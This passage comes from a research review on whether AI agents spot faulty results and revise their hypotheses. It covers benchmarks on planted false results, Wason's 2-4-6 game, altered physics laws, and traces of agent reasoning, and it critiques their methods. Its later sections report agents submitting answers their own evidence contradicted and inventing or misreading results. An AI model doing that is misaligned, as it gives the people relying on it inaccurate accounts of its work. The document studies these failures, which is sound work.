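Chen and Arifuzzaman then put Haiku in a scaffold that makes it plan before it starts and check its answer at the end. The plan lists the goals, the likely input files and the topics the answer should cover, but gives no hints about the particular problems. Haiku's overall warning rate rose from 74% to 90%, and its rate for unmentioned problems rose from 57% to 74%. They conclude that many warnings had been missing because the agent's routine didn't require them, not because the model couldn't find the problems.

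That conclusion seems to conflict with Posit's, but both could be right about their own tests. Any agent that looks for a partial date range will find it, but it may not see a faint cluster in a plot however often the user asks. The UNLV result also comes from a single model, and the scaffold didn't help two weaker ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini.

A larger problem is that the scoring rewards relevant warnings but does not penalize irrelevant ones. An agent attaching the same long list of possible problems to every answer would score very well. Some of the scaffold's gain could therefore come from more warnings of every kind. Chen and Arifuzzaman leave it to future work to measure how often the scaffold is right to call for a human.

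### False results in a scientific investigation

In the tests so far, the agent received the faulty data at the start. In an investigation, results arrive one at a time, and the agent has to decide whether to trust each one before choosing the next step. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tests this using 30 neuroscience papers, each broken down into its research question, subtopics, studies and results.

The agent proposes a subtopic and then a study. A program matches each proposal to the closest subtopic or study in the paper, or gives hints until the agent proposes a valid one. The agent receives the result as text and can then repeat the study, explore another subtopic or draw a conclusion. Under the instructions, repeating a study is appropriate if the result differs from expectations or seems unreliable.

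The program randomly replaces true results with false ones, at a rate the tester sets. The false results contradict the paper but are plausible enough to deceive. Cui counts a false result as spotted if the agent immediately repeats the study. These tests used ten of the papers, with three runs per paper at each rate. The models, all from 2025, were o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

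The agents generally repeated more studies as false results became more common. They repeated far more studies after false results than after true ones, but they still let many false results pass.

For comparison, Cui showed the models the false results outside the investigation and asked directly whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right about half the time, which is chance level. Within the investigation, the share of false results that agents spotted could be even lower. Cui attributes the drop to "cognitive tunneling", in which a model that has to follow a long investigation and keep its account coherent focuses less on whether the latest result is credible.

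The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two situations differ in more than the length of the conversation. The direct question has two possible answers and makes clear that validity is in doubt. The investigation has three options, and a repeat uses one of a limited number of turns. An agent might also write that a result looked odd and check it by exploring a related subtopic, which would count as a miss.

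A more serious problem is that the control, as Cui describes it, contained only false results. A model that called everything invalid would score 100%, so a score of 50% is little evidence that a model can tell false results from true ones. Suppose a model calls half of the false results and half of the true ones invalid, so that its verdicts don't help identify the false ones. Suppose that in the investigation the same model repeats 30% of the studies with false results and 3% of those with true ones. It now spots fewer false results, but its choice of which studies to repeat does help identify them, because a repeat is ten times as likely after a false result as after a true one. These percentages are invented, but agents did repeat studies much less often after true results, which suggests that they could tell the two apart to some extent.

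Even an expert may have no reason to suspect a plausible false finding, so nobody should expect a perfect score. Models that remember the original paper would have an advantage. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training data ended, but Cui doesn't report separately how many false results they spotted in those papers.

As with the reading of 11.0, repeating a measurement helps most when the second result doesn't share the first one's possible faults. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered what a data agent's tools returned while leaving the underlying tables correct. In one example, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue and receives the right amount with the wrong store's name. Across three scaffolds, success rates on 118 tasks fell from 92–99% to 59–67%. When only the first result was wrong, running the agent again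 recovered some of the loss. When later results could be wrong too, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the false answer.

### Hits and false alarms

A system that questions every result will catch every fault, but its warnings are useless because they don't distinguish faulty results from sound ones. A tester therefore needs to measure both the hit rate, which is the share of faulty results that the system questions, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound results that it questions.

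The table applies invented rates to 1,000 results, of which 50 are faulty.

| System | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | none given |
| Doubts everything | 100% | 100% | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Nervous | 90% | 30% | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| Selective | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 61% |

A test that measured only hits would rank the nervous AI system well above the selective one, even though 86% of the nervous system's warnings are wrong. By Bayes' rule, a warning multiplies the odds of a fault by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 3 for the nervous system and 30 for the selective one.

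The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common faults are. If half the results were faulty, that share would rise to 75% for the system that warns readily and 97% for the selective one. Tests often plant faults in half or all of the cases, so a system that warns readily can look much better in a test than in ordinary work.

Doubt is calibrated when its strength matches the chance that something is wrong. The selective system should give its warnings a probability of about 61%, and someone should then check the data before discarding them. The better system depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and how much time is available for checking. In a drug trial, catching 15 more faults might well justify 281 extra checks, but an analyst with only an afternoon would probably choose the selective system.

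Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often tool-using agents reported problems in runs with and without a planted fault. The agents booked travel, managed files and did similar tasks. In each run with a fault, he interfered with one tool call. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs without a planted fault.

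The ratio of the last two rates is about 2.2, so a warning about an apparently normal value is only slightly more than one bit of evidence that the value is wrong. If 5% of values were wrong, about one warning in ten would be right. The real figure may be somewhat better, because the simulated environments also produce genuine problems, such as an insufficient balance, and some of the warnings in the 26.8% were probably justified. A language model did the classifying, and it agreed with a human on 86% of the runs that both judged.

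Agents generally seem to handle wrong values worse than explicit errors. In *AgentCheck* (2026), all five agents did worst on faults with no error message, such as outdated or contradictory data. When the testers asked for India's current population and supplied the 2011 census, three agents gave the old figure as current, while two noticed the year and found a newer figure.

Most of the tests in this section measure false alarms only indirectly or not at all:

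| Test | What counts as a hit | Check on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| bluffbench2 | mentioning the planted fault | none reported |
| RADAR | right answer from a faulty table | indirect: accuracy on clean tables |
| DiscRun-Bench | warning about a real problem | none |
| InquiTree | repeating a study after a false result | yes: repeats after true results |
| Tao and Yin | saying that a tool's result looks wrong | indirect: success with correct results |
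| Kraishan | treating a faulty result as a problem | yes: runs without a planted fault |

The indirect checks are still useful. A model that wrongly deleted sound rows from RADAR's clean tables would usually get the wrong answer, so o4-mini's perfect score there suggests that the warning about faults didn't make it reject sound data often enough to spoil its answers. In bluffbench2, a vague remark that the data might have problems shouldn't earn credit, because the model has to mention the particular fault. But a model that reported ten specific faults in every plot could do well, and detecting this would require plots of sound data.

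*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) supplies such controls for systems that check other agents' work. It pairs each of 637 faulty runs with a sound version from the same episode, and subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. A system that doubts everything therefore scores zero, as does one that trusts everything. But this score would rank the over-suspicious system in the example slightly above the selective one, by 60 points to 58, so testers should publish the two rates as well as the difference.

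A test also needs something to compare the agent with. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026) tried seven ways of detecting planted errors in three datasets. The simplest, an ordinary program with fixed checks and no agent, struck the best balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. It found 48% of the errors, and 69% of its warnings were right.

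## Do models try to refute their own hypotheses, and drop them when they fail?

In the tests described so far, the testers planted the evidence that should have changed the agent's conclusion. An agent that plans its own experiments has to find such evidence itself, and it won't if it only runs experiments that its hypothesis is bound to pass. Psychologists have studied this habit in people since 1960, when Peter Wason published a guessing game about triples of numbers. Researchers now test language models with the same game.

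### The 2-4-6 game

An experimenter has a rule in mind and tells the player that 2-4-6 fits it. The player proposes other triples, gets a "yes" or "no" for each, and announces the rule when ready. Suppose the player guesses that each number is two more than the one before ("add two"), while the hidden rule is any three numbers in increasing order. A short game might go like this:

| Triple proposed | Fits "add two"? | Experimenter's answer | Effect on the guess |
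|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes | survives |
| 21-23-25 | yes | yes | survives |
| 6-4-2 | no | no | survives |
| 1-2-3 | no | yes | refuted |

The player could have continued with 100-102-104 and thousands of similar triples, and the answer would always have been "yes", because every triple that fits "add two" is also increasing. Since both rules predict that answer, it provides no evidence for choosing between them. Only a triple that breaks the guess but fits the hidden rule can expose the error. The triple 6-4-2 didn't help because it breaks both.

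Such triples are easy to find. If the numbers run from −99 to 100, there are 8 million possible triples, of which 196 fit "add two" and about 1.3 million are increasing. A player who chose triples at random would refute the guess with about one triple in six.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of Wason's 29 participants announced the right rule on their first attempt and 21 eventually found it. The six made 1.79 tests that did not fit their current guess for every test that did. The ratio was 0.24 among participants whose first announcement was wrong.

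### When testing for a "yes" makes sense

In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that testing cases you expect to fit isn't necessarily a bias. If the two rules in Wason's game were swapped, the player would guess "increasing numbers" and the hidden rule would be "add two". The player might then try 1-2-3, expecting a "yes", and the "no" would refute the guess at once. Such tests can expose an error whenever the hidden rule excludes something the guess allows. They fail in Wason's original game because the hidden rule allows everything the guess allows, and more.

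The strategy can also be much faster. Suppose a biologist guesses that a particular list of 100 genes, out of 20,000, respond to a drug. In fact 100 genes respond, but only 50 of them are on the list. Testing a gene on the list will contradict the guess half the time, compared with about once in 400 tries for a gene that isn't on it. It makes sense to start with the list, although testing only those genes will never find the 50 responding genes that are missing from it.

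A test's value depends more on whether a plausible rival hypothesis predicts a different result than on whether the test fits the current hypothesis. Counting confirming and disconfirming tests is therefore only a rough guide to how well someone is investigating.

### Language models play the game

Jhaveri and colleagues mention two earlier studies that gave the task to language models. Daniel O'Leary's small study compared pairs of successive guesses but did not look at which triples the models chose to test. Banatt and colleagues let models propose up to 30 triples before guessing on each of 50 problems, and no model solved more than 26% of them.

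For their own version, Jhaveri and colleagues had a language model write ten groups of four rules, then replaced one rule in each group with a rule people had come up with in earlier experiments. Each starting triple fits all four rules in its group. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". A model that settles on the first pattern it finds will therefore often be wrong.

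The test set has 16 rules and 80 games of 45 rounds each. In every round, the model states its current guess, proposes a triple, and learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule. It gets no feedback on the guess itself. A second language model translates each guess into a short program, which checks whether the proposed triple fits the guess. The ratio of triples that don't fit the guess to triples that do is the same one Wason used.

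The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so the table below has eleven entries. The last two columns show success rates with extra instructions.

| Model | Reasoning | Success (%) | Ratio | "Think in opposites" (%) | "Dual goal" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 73 | 0.66 | 78 | 78 |
| QwQ-32B | on | 50 | 0.36 | 59 | 58 |
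| Qwen3-32B | on | 41 | 0.14 | 61 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | on | 35 | 0.32 | 46 | 50 |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 34 | 0.19 | 48 | 58 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 21 | 0.15 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 33 | 0.50 | 36 | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 23 | 0.72 | 29 | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | off | 21 | 0.37 | 38 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | off | 11 | 0.25 | 16 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 6 | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |

Without extra instructions, every model ran more tests that fit its guess than tests that violated it. GPT-4o found nine of the 80 rules, all with the guess it made before testing anything. Its 45 tests per game never led it to another rule.

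Models with a higher ratio generally found more rules, as Wason's participants did. But the ratio explains only part of the difference. When the researchers turned reasoning on for the three Qwen3 models, success went up but the ratio went down. One possible reason is that a model that doesn't reason first may accidentally propose a triple that doesn't fit its guess, and the measure counts this as an attempt at refutation.

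Klayman and Ha's objection also applies to some of these games. Jhaveri and colleagues use Wason's ratio on the grounds that their hidden rules are generally broad, but three of the 16 are very narrow: all primes, all cubes, and all ending in 1. Suppose the rule is "all cubes" and the model guesses "exactly two odd numbers". If it tests 1-2-3, the triple fits the guess but the answer is "no", which refutes the guess. The ratio still counts this as a confirming test.

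With reasoning on, all the models did better on the five rules about number properties, which include those three, than on rules about order. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% on the property rules and 60% on the order rules, while Qwen3-8B scored 48% and 8%. Klayman and Ha would predict this, but properties such as "prime" may simply be easier to think of.

The success rate has a different weakness. It counts a game as a success if any of the model's guesses is right, even if the model later replaces that guess with a wrong one. It therefore shows whether a model reached the right rule, but not whether the model would have put that rule in a write-up.

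### Instructions that made models test more widely

Both extra instructions come from experiments with people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick one feature of the previous triple and test a triple with the opposite feature. If the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the model suspects that the last two numbers must be equal, it should try a triple in which they differ. "Dual goal" gives the name DAX to triples that fit the rule and MED to those that don't, and asks the model to find the rule for each. A triple that breaks the main guess then becomes an example for the other rule the model is trying to find.

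With reasoning on, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the first instruction and 57% with the second. With reasoning off, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first but fell to 13% with the second. The improvement from 42% to 56% in the paper's abstract matches only the results with reasoning on. Many models also wrote more per turn under these instructions, so extra reasoning may explain some of the gain. It can't explain all of it, because QwQ-32B wrote less with "think in opposites" and still improved from 50% to 59%.

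The researchers then collected the tests that Qwen3 models proposed when instructed to "think in opposites", and trained Qwen3 models to produce the same tests without the instruction. On new rules, the trained models did about as well as models that received the instruction. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 32-billion-parameter model's tests found almost three times as many rules as it had before training.

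Some of this improvement carried over to other tasks. In the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed for children, a machine turns on when certain objects are placed on it, and the player must work out which objects matter and how they combine. Training on number triples improved the Qwen3 models on this test too, but less than giving them the instruction directly, which raised Qwen3-32B's score from 57% to 86%.

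The researchers also gave the models competition mathematics problems with up to five retries. On the AIME 2025 problems, training raised the smaller model's final score from 33% to 60%. The larger model's gain, from 73% to 80%, could easily be due to chance.

The mathematics result is only loosely connected to noticing contradictions, since the model looked for a new approach only after the researchers told it that its answer was wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues also compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so practice at long reasoning may have helped as much as practice at refutation. All the models they tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so we don't know how the models of late 2026 would do.

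### Laws that the model already knows

At the start of the number game, a model has only one triple to support its guess, whereas in physics it has already seen the relevant laws many times in training. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, by Kargi Chauhan of the University of California, Santa Cruz, describes Synthetic Universes, a benchmark that tests what happens when one of those laws is wrong.

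The benchmark simulates pairs of worlds, one that follows the textbook law and a twin that follows a slightly different one. In ordinary gravity, the force falls as the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the force. In the twin, the force falls as distance to the power 2.3, so the same doubling leaves about a fifth. Under the textbook law, an orbiting body returns to its closest point after exactly one revolution. In the twin, a body in a nearly circular orbit travels 360°/√(3 − 2.3), or about 430°, between closest points, so the closest point moves forward by about 70° each time.

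The agent, a copy of Claude Code with Python and the usual scientific libraries, gets a table of observations with neutral variable names. It has to report the law behind them. Chauhan scores the answer in two ways:

- **Prediction.** A program runs the reported law forward and compares it with a later stretch of the same motion, and with a new motion from different starting conditions. The error must stay within a fixed limit of 0.10 on both.
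- **Mechanism.** A separate program checks whether the reported formula has the same form as the law that generated the data.

The table gives the results for the altered worlds.

| World | Textbook law | Altered law | Predicted correctly | Found the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | force grows with stretch to the power 1 | power 1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | force falls with distance to the power 2 | power 2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
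| Drag | force grows with speed to the power 1 | power 1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | force follows the sine of the angle | extra term at large angles | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Conservation | a conserved quantity | flawed, see below | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Coupling | an interaction between bodies | under review | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | | | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The agent both found the right law and predicted well in only two of the 20 runs. In six, it predicted well with the wrong law, and in three it found the right law but predicted badly. The other nine include two answers that the grading program couldn't read.

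In the gravity runs, the agent usually gave up the textbook law. In one run, it used the movement of the orbit's closest point to reject an exponent of 2 and arrived at 2.30. Most of these runs still failed the prediction test, probably because small errors in the fitted numbers accumulate over many orbits.

In one run on drag, by contrast, the agent let the exponent vary freely and found that about 1.54 fitted best, close to the true 1.6, but it reported the textbook linear law because that was simpler. The answer passed both times, with prediction errors of 0.023 and 0.084, though the second was close to the limit. A moving object slows down under either law, so the two laws predict similar motion.

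In terms of the six steps from the first section, the agent calculated the contradicting number and wrote it down, but did not revise its conclusion. Choosing the simpler law isn't always a mistake. An exponent of 1 would have been reasonable if the data had fixed the exponent only to within 0.6 either way, but not if they had fixed it to within 0.05. In both cases, a reader needed to know that the best fit was 1.54.

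Agents have a similar problem with data from real research. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which includes 118 problems from ongoing research, reports that agents don't consistently select the best of the candidate laws they produce.

### An unfinished study with two controls

Chauhan planned 60 runs, half of them in textbook worlds, and had attempted 23 when the paper was submitted. One crashed. Of the 22 graded runs, 20 were in altered worlds and two were in textbook worlds. The agent succeeded on both measures in both textbook runs, but with so few runs, its true success rate there could be as low as 34%.

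The study had almost no control runs, so we can't tell how much the textbook law interfered. An agent that found the mechanism in 25% of altered worlds might do little better in textbook worlds if the data were hard to analyse. Chauhan acknowledges this and claims only that predicting well and finding the right mechanism are separate achievements. The study also didn't compare the agent with a program that searches for formulas without any knowledge of physics. If such a program also settled on linear drag, the agent's training would be a poor explanation for why the agent did.

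In the conservation world, agents kept finding a quantity that was conserved in the simulation but that Chauhan hadn't meant to put there. The grading program marked this answer wrong even though the data supported it. Chauhan has since excluded these runs from any conclusion about prior knowledge.

### Could the data have separated the two laws?

A tester has to show that the data could rule out the textbook law before blaming an agent for keeping it. Otherwise the agent is like a player who can't tell the two rules apart because every triple seen so far fits both.

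Suppose an agent measures gravity at distances 1.00 and 1.05, and each reading has a random error of 2%. Exponents of 2 and 2.3 predict force ratios that differ by about 1.5%, which is less than the error in a single reading. The agent would need about 34 readings at each distance for the difference to reach three standard deviations. If it measured at distances 1 and 4 instead, the predicted ratios would differ by about 50%, and one reading at each distance would be enough.

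Chauhan's pendulum shows the same thing. In one run, the agent reported a law that is accurate only for small swings, yet its prediction errors on new data were below 0.01. The new data came from a region where this law and the correct one nearly agree. The law failed the mechanism check, which covered a wider range of angles.

To check whether the data can decide, Chauhan proposes fitting both laws with an ordinary numerical program and comparing them. The altered law has an extra adjustable number, the exponent, so it will always fit at least as well. The comparison therefore uses the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each adjustable number:

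BIC = N × ln E + k × ln N

Here N is the number of observations, E is the average squared error of the fit, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and a lower value is better. With 100 observations, an extra parameter is worth including if it reduces the average squared error by more than about 4.5%. If the altered law has the lower value and also passes the prediction tests, the data were good enough, and an agent that missed the law has failed. If it has the higher value, the run is not evidence that the agent was stubborn.

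Chauhan had not finished this check by submission, so none of the failures in the table has passed it. The gravity runs are the least affected, because an agent that recovers a power near 2.3 has shown that it can be found from the data. A planned follow-up would keep the law fixed and show the agent progressively more of the orbit or larger stretches of the spring. If agents abandoned the textbook law more often as the evidence grew stronger, that would show much more convincingly that they respond to evidence. By Bayes' rule, they should switch when the evidence outweighs their prior odds in favor of the textbook law.

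### NewtonBench

An agent that chooses its own experiments has to collect data that can distinguish between candidate laws. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered laws from 12 areas of physics and let agents experiment on simulations of them. In a gravity task, for example, the agent picks two masses and a distance, and the simulation returns the force.

The benchmark's 324 tasks vary in the difficulty of the altered formula (easy, medium or hard) and in whether the agent can measure its effect directly or only as one part of a simple or complex system. An answer counts as correct if a language model judges the submitted formula equivalent to the hidden one. This judge agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time.

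Of the 11 models in the original study, GPT-5 scored highest with 75.9%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.4%. On the hardest formulas in the most complex systems, they scored 40.3% and 16.7%, and no other model reached 6%.

The newest scores come from Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. They tested three smaller models, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026, and the scores can't be reliably compared with GPT-5's because the set-ups differ. The first three columns of percentages are for a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and experiments. The last two are for the same models in other scaffolds.

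| Model | All tasks | Easiest tasks | Hardest tasks | With refutation tests | With EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 86.1 | 3.7 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 78.7 | 7.4 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5 | 94.4 | 12.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 |

Models can abandon a textbook law. On the easiest tasks, where the new formula was simple and the model could measure the law's effect directly, each of these three models did so in more than three-quarters of cases. The task openly asks the model to discover a law, which may make it more willing to doubt the familiar one. Since accuracy collapses as the formulas and systems become more complicated, much of the failure probably comes from the difficulty of the analysis.

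A tester would need matched tasks with the original laws to measure how much prior knowledge adds. Some other benchmarks include part of this comparison. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) begins with one scene in which physics is normal, and *PhysGym* varies how much prior knowledge the agent receives.

Altering a known formula may also be too easy a test. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises benchmarks that change the numbers in a standard law and tell the agent which variables matter, because they leave out the conceptual part of discovery. Its own worlds have more unusual forces. When Yu and colleagues tested the basic agent on these worlds, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 6.1% at the first attempt and the other two models passed none.

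NewtonBench also supports Chauhan's distinction between predicting data and identifying the mechanism behind it. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random error to the measurements that GPT-5 mini received. Even an error level of 0.0001 reduced the share of correct formulas by 12–16%. As the error increased further, the model found fewer correct formulas, but the formulas it submitted predicted the data about as well as before.

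Giving agents a tool for running code helped the weaker models, which struggled with arithmetic, but slightly lowered the scores of the stronger ones. GPT-5 mini used code mostly to fit formulas to data it already had. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a good fit led the stronger models to settle on an adequate formula too early. As evidence, which they call only suggestive, they report that Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer phrases such as "what if" and "alternatively" once it had the tool. If they are right, the models made the same mistake as someone who tests 8-10-12 and stops, since a formula that fits every point measured so far may fail at the next distance.

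### What happens when a scaffold insists on refutation

One of the scaffolds that Yu and colleagues tested, named Popper after the philosopher Karl Popper, requires an attempt to refute each law before the agent submits it. The scaffold designs and runs experiments meant to prove the law wrong, then reports to the agent whether the law passed. On NewtonBench, this raised the scores of the two Gemini models by about seven points each and left Muse Glimmer's unchanged.

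The results were less consistent in chemistry, where the agents had to find the law governing the speed of an enzyme reaction. Refutation tests raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 64% to 75% but lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash from 88% to 70%. A refutation test helps only if it is well designed and the agent draws the right conclusion from it. A bad test could make an agent drop a correct law.

Yu and colleagues also sorted the basic agent's mistakes in 243 NewtonBench runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 15.7% of the runs, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. In 25.1%, it made claims that its own data didn't support, for instance by misreading or inventing a result. Their scaffold, EpiCompass, lists the agent's hypotheses and marks whether each experiment supports or contradicts each one. It reduced the first kind of mistake to 9.5% of runs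 and the second to 19.8%.

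## Do research agents revise their beliefs during a long investigation?

An agent that works through dozens of steps has many chances to revise its beliefs, but its final answer doesn't show how often it did. Researchers have to read the trace to find out, as Yu and colleagues did for NewtonBench. Ríos-García and colleagues had already read traces across eight scientific domains, in a project with more than 25,000 agent runs.

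In four of the eight domains, the agent mostly carries out a known procedure: simulating molecules, modelling a catalyst surface, training a program to predict a material's properties, or operating an atomic force microscope. In three, the agent has to work out something hidden, such as the structure of an unknown molecule, the ions in a solution, or the wiring of a circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between.

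The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple scaffolds. ReAct makes the model write out its reasoning with each tool call, while the other scaffold lets it call tools without doing so. Agents did well on the procedural tasks when the instructions were detailed. On the hardest versions of the molecule and ion tasks, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

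### How a trace becomes a graph

To study the reasoning itself, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 626 traces, all from the ReAct scaffold. It first marked what the agent was doing in each message:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | a claim about the answer that the agent could still revise |
| Test | an action that seeks new information, such as a measurement |
| Evidence | whatever a tool returns |
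| Judgement | an interpretation that goes beyond repeating the tool's output |
| Commitment | holding to an answer that the evidence doesn't fully support |

It then drew arrows between the labelled items. An arrow can show, for example, that a test produced some evidence, that the evidence informed a judgement, or that a judgement contradicts a hypothesis. The paper also lists updating a belief as a kind of step, but in the instructions to the labelling model, an update is an arrow from an old hypothesis to its replacement. Every label and arrow needs a supporting quotation from the trace.

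A program then searches each graph for predefined patterns. If no arrow leads out of a piece of evidence, the agent gathered it but did not use it. If the graph has no update arrow, the agent never revised a belief.

One of the published examples comes from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique that chemists use to work out a molecule's structure. Each signal in a hydrogen NMR spectrum has a position, measured in parts per million (ppm), and a strength that shows how many hydrogen atoms produced it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the measured spectrum of an unknown compound and went through these steps:

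1. It proposed a structure containing an isopropyl group (hypothesis).
2. It simulated the spectrum of that structure (test).
3. The simulation showed a signal at 1.46 ppm from six hydrogens, while the measured spectrum had one at 1.43 ppm from only three (evidence).
4. It pointed out the mismatch and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester" (judgement, with an arrow marking a contradiction of the hypothesis).
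5. Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, explaining that simulations are approximations and can have errors (commitment).

The graph has an arrow for the contradiction but none for an update, a pattern that the researchers call contradiction without repair.

The agent's excuse could account for the small difference in position but not for the number of hydrogens, because an isopropyl group has two identical methyl groups with three hydrogens each. The agent also cited as support a signal at 5.05 ppm, split into four peaks. Such a signal normally has one more peak than there are neighbouring hydrogens, so four peaks suggest three neighbours, whereas the corresponding hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six. In terms of the six steps from the first section, the agent registered and reported the anomaly, explained it without checking the explanation, and left its conclusion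 unchanged.

### What the rates measure

The table shows the percentage of traces that contain each pattern at least once.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathered but not used | 81 | 77 | 35 | 68 |
| Hypothesis never tested | 48 | 44 | 72 | 53 |
| Beliefs never updated | 57 | 78 | 82 | 71 |
| Belief revised after refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 | 26 |
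| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

(An appendix to the paper gives very different figures in its text, including revision after refutation in only 4% of Claude's traces and 1% of GPT-4o's. The overall rates agree with the figures in the table.)

The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused result, so longer traces are more likely to be counted. Even if an agent had only a 5% chance of ignoring any one result, it would have a 68% chance of leaving at least one unused in a trace with 22 results.

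The labelling instructions also treat every tool output as evidence, apparently even a message that only confirms a file was copied. This may help explain why the pattern was most common in the procedural domains, at 82%, and least common in the domains where the agent had to test hypotheses, at 60%. It may also be why Claude, which performed best and made the most tool calls, left evidence unused in more of its traces than the other models did.

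The revision figures have a different problem. The 71% includes any trace in which the agent had no reason to revise because its first hypothesis was right. Revising in 26% of traces would be a very poor record if every trace contained contradicting evidence, but if only half did, agents would have revised in about half of the traces where revision was warranted.

The rates for each model give a rough estimate of how often it revises a belief when the data contradict it. Claude left a contradiction without repair in 23% of its traces and revised a belief after a refutation in 41%. If no trace had both, 64% of traces contained a contradiction, and Claude revised its belief in just under two-thirds of those. The same calculation gives 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-OSS. The true shares would be higher if some traces had both patterns, and lower if some contradictions led the agent to consider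 a rival hypothesis without adopting it.

The labelling model could mark a contradiction only if the trace stated it explicitly, so the estimate leaves out any that the agent did not mention. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with a comment by N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, who told Science News that AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" despite clear contrary evidence. The agents sometimes did refuse, but they also revised their beliefs fairly often once they had stated the contradiction.

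### Can a language model label the reasoning correctly?

Three experts checked the labels and arrows in 25 traces. They agreed with the labelling model on 95.7% of the items and with one another on 92.6%. Because the experts judged almost everything correct, these figures are not very informative; two reviewers who approved every item without reading it would agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.07. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that adjusts for such lopsided verdicts, and it gave 0.85.

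The experts also seem to have reviewed the labels and arrows the model had produced, which is a poor way to find arrows it had left out. Missing arrows matter most here because evidence counts as unused when no arrow leads out of it. The model was instructed to omit an arrow if it was uncertain. It also worked through each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss that an agent used a result much later. Both choices would make agents look more careless than they were.

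In the paper's example of unused evidence, the agent retrieves a list of 20 possible molecules that includes the right one, then guesses at other structures. The graph shows the list as unused, but the agent had written that it would focus on the molecules in the list with methyl ester groups, so one could also say that it used the list badly.

An agent can also revise a belief without announcing it. In another published example, GPT-4o mistakes a directory called SW for a data file. The graph records no revision of this belief, but by the time a later simulation fails, the agent's script refers to a file inside that directory, so the agent had apparently corrected the mistake without comment. This report's definition of noticing would count that correction because it shows in the agent's actions.

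A written explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares a model's reasoning text to the noises someone might make on the phone to convince a fitness trainer that they are doing crunches. Science News reports that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still give right answers. The results an agent discusses may therefore not be the ones that influenced its answer.

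The study has no human comparison. Nobody has labelled chemists' working notes in the same way, so it isn't clear how unusual it is to leave a result unused during an analysis. The astronomers whom Trickett and colleagues filmed also tried to set one anomaly aside.

### Starting from another run's reasoning

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether better reasoning at the start would help an agent finish well. They took steps from an earlier run that had either succeeded or failed, placed them in a new agent's conversation history, and repeated the tool calls so that the results were up to date. They did not tell the new agent that the steps came from another run. Some agents received the first one or two steps, and others received all but the last one or two. The researchers chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time and ran 15 trials in each condition.

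Agents had a higher success rate at predicting material properties when they were given just one or two steps from a successful run. They improved at identifying molecules and ions and at planning syntheses only when they received nearly the whole run. Ríos-García and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness lies in the model and that better context can't fix it.

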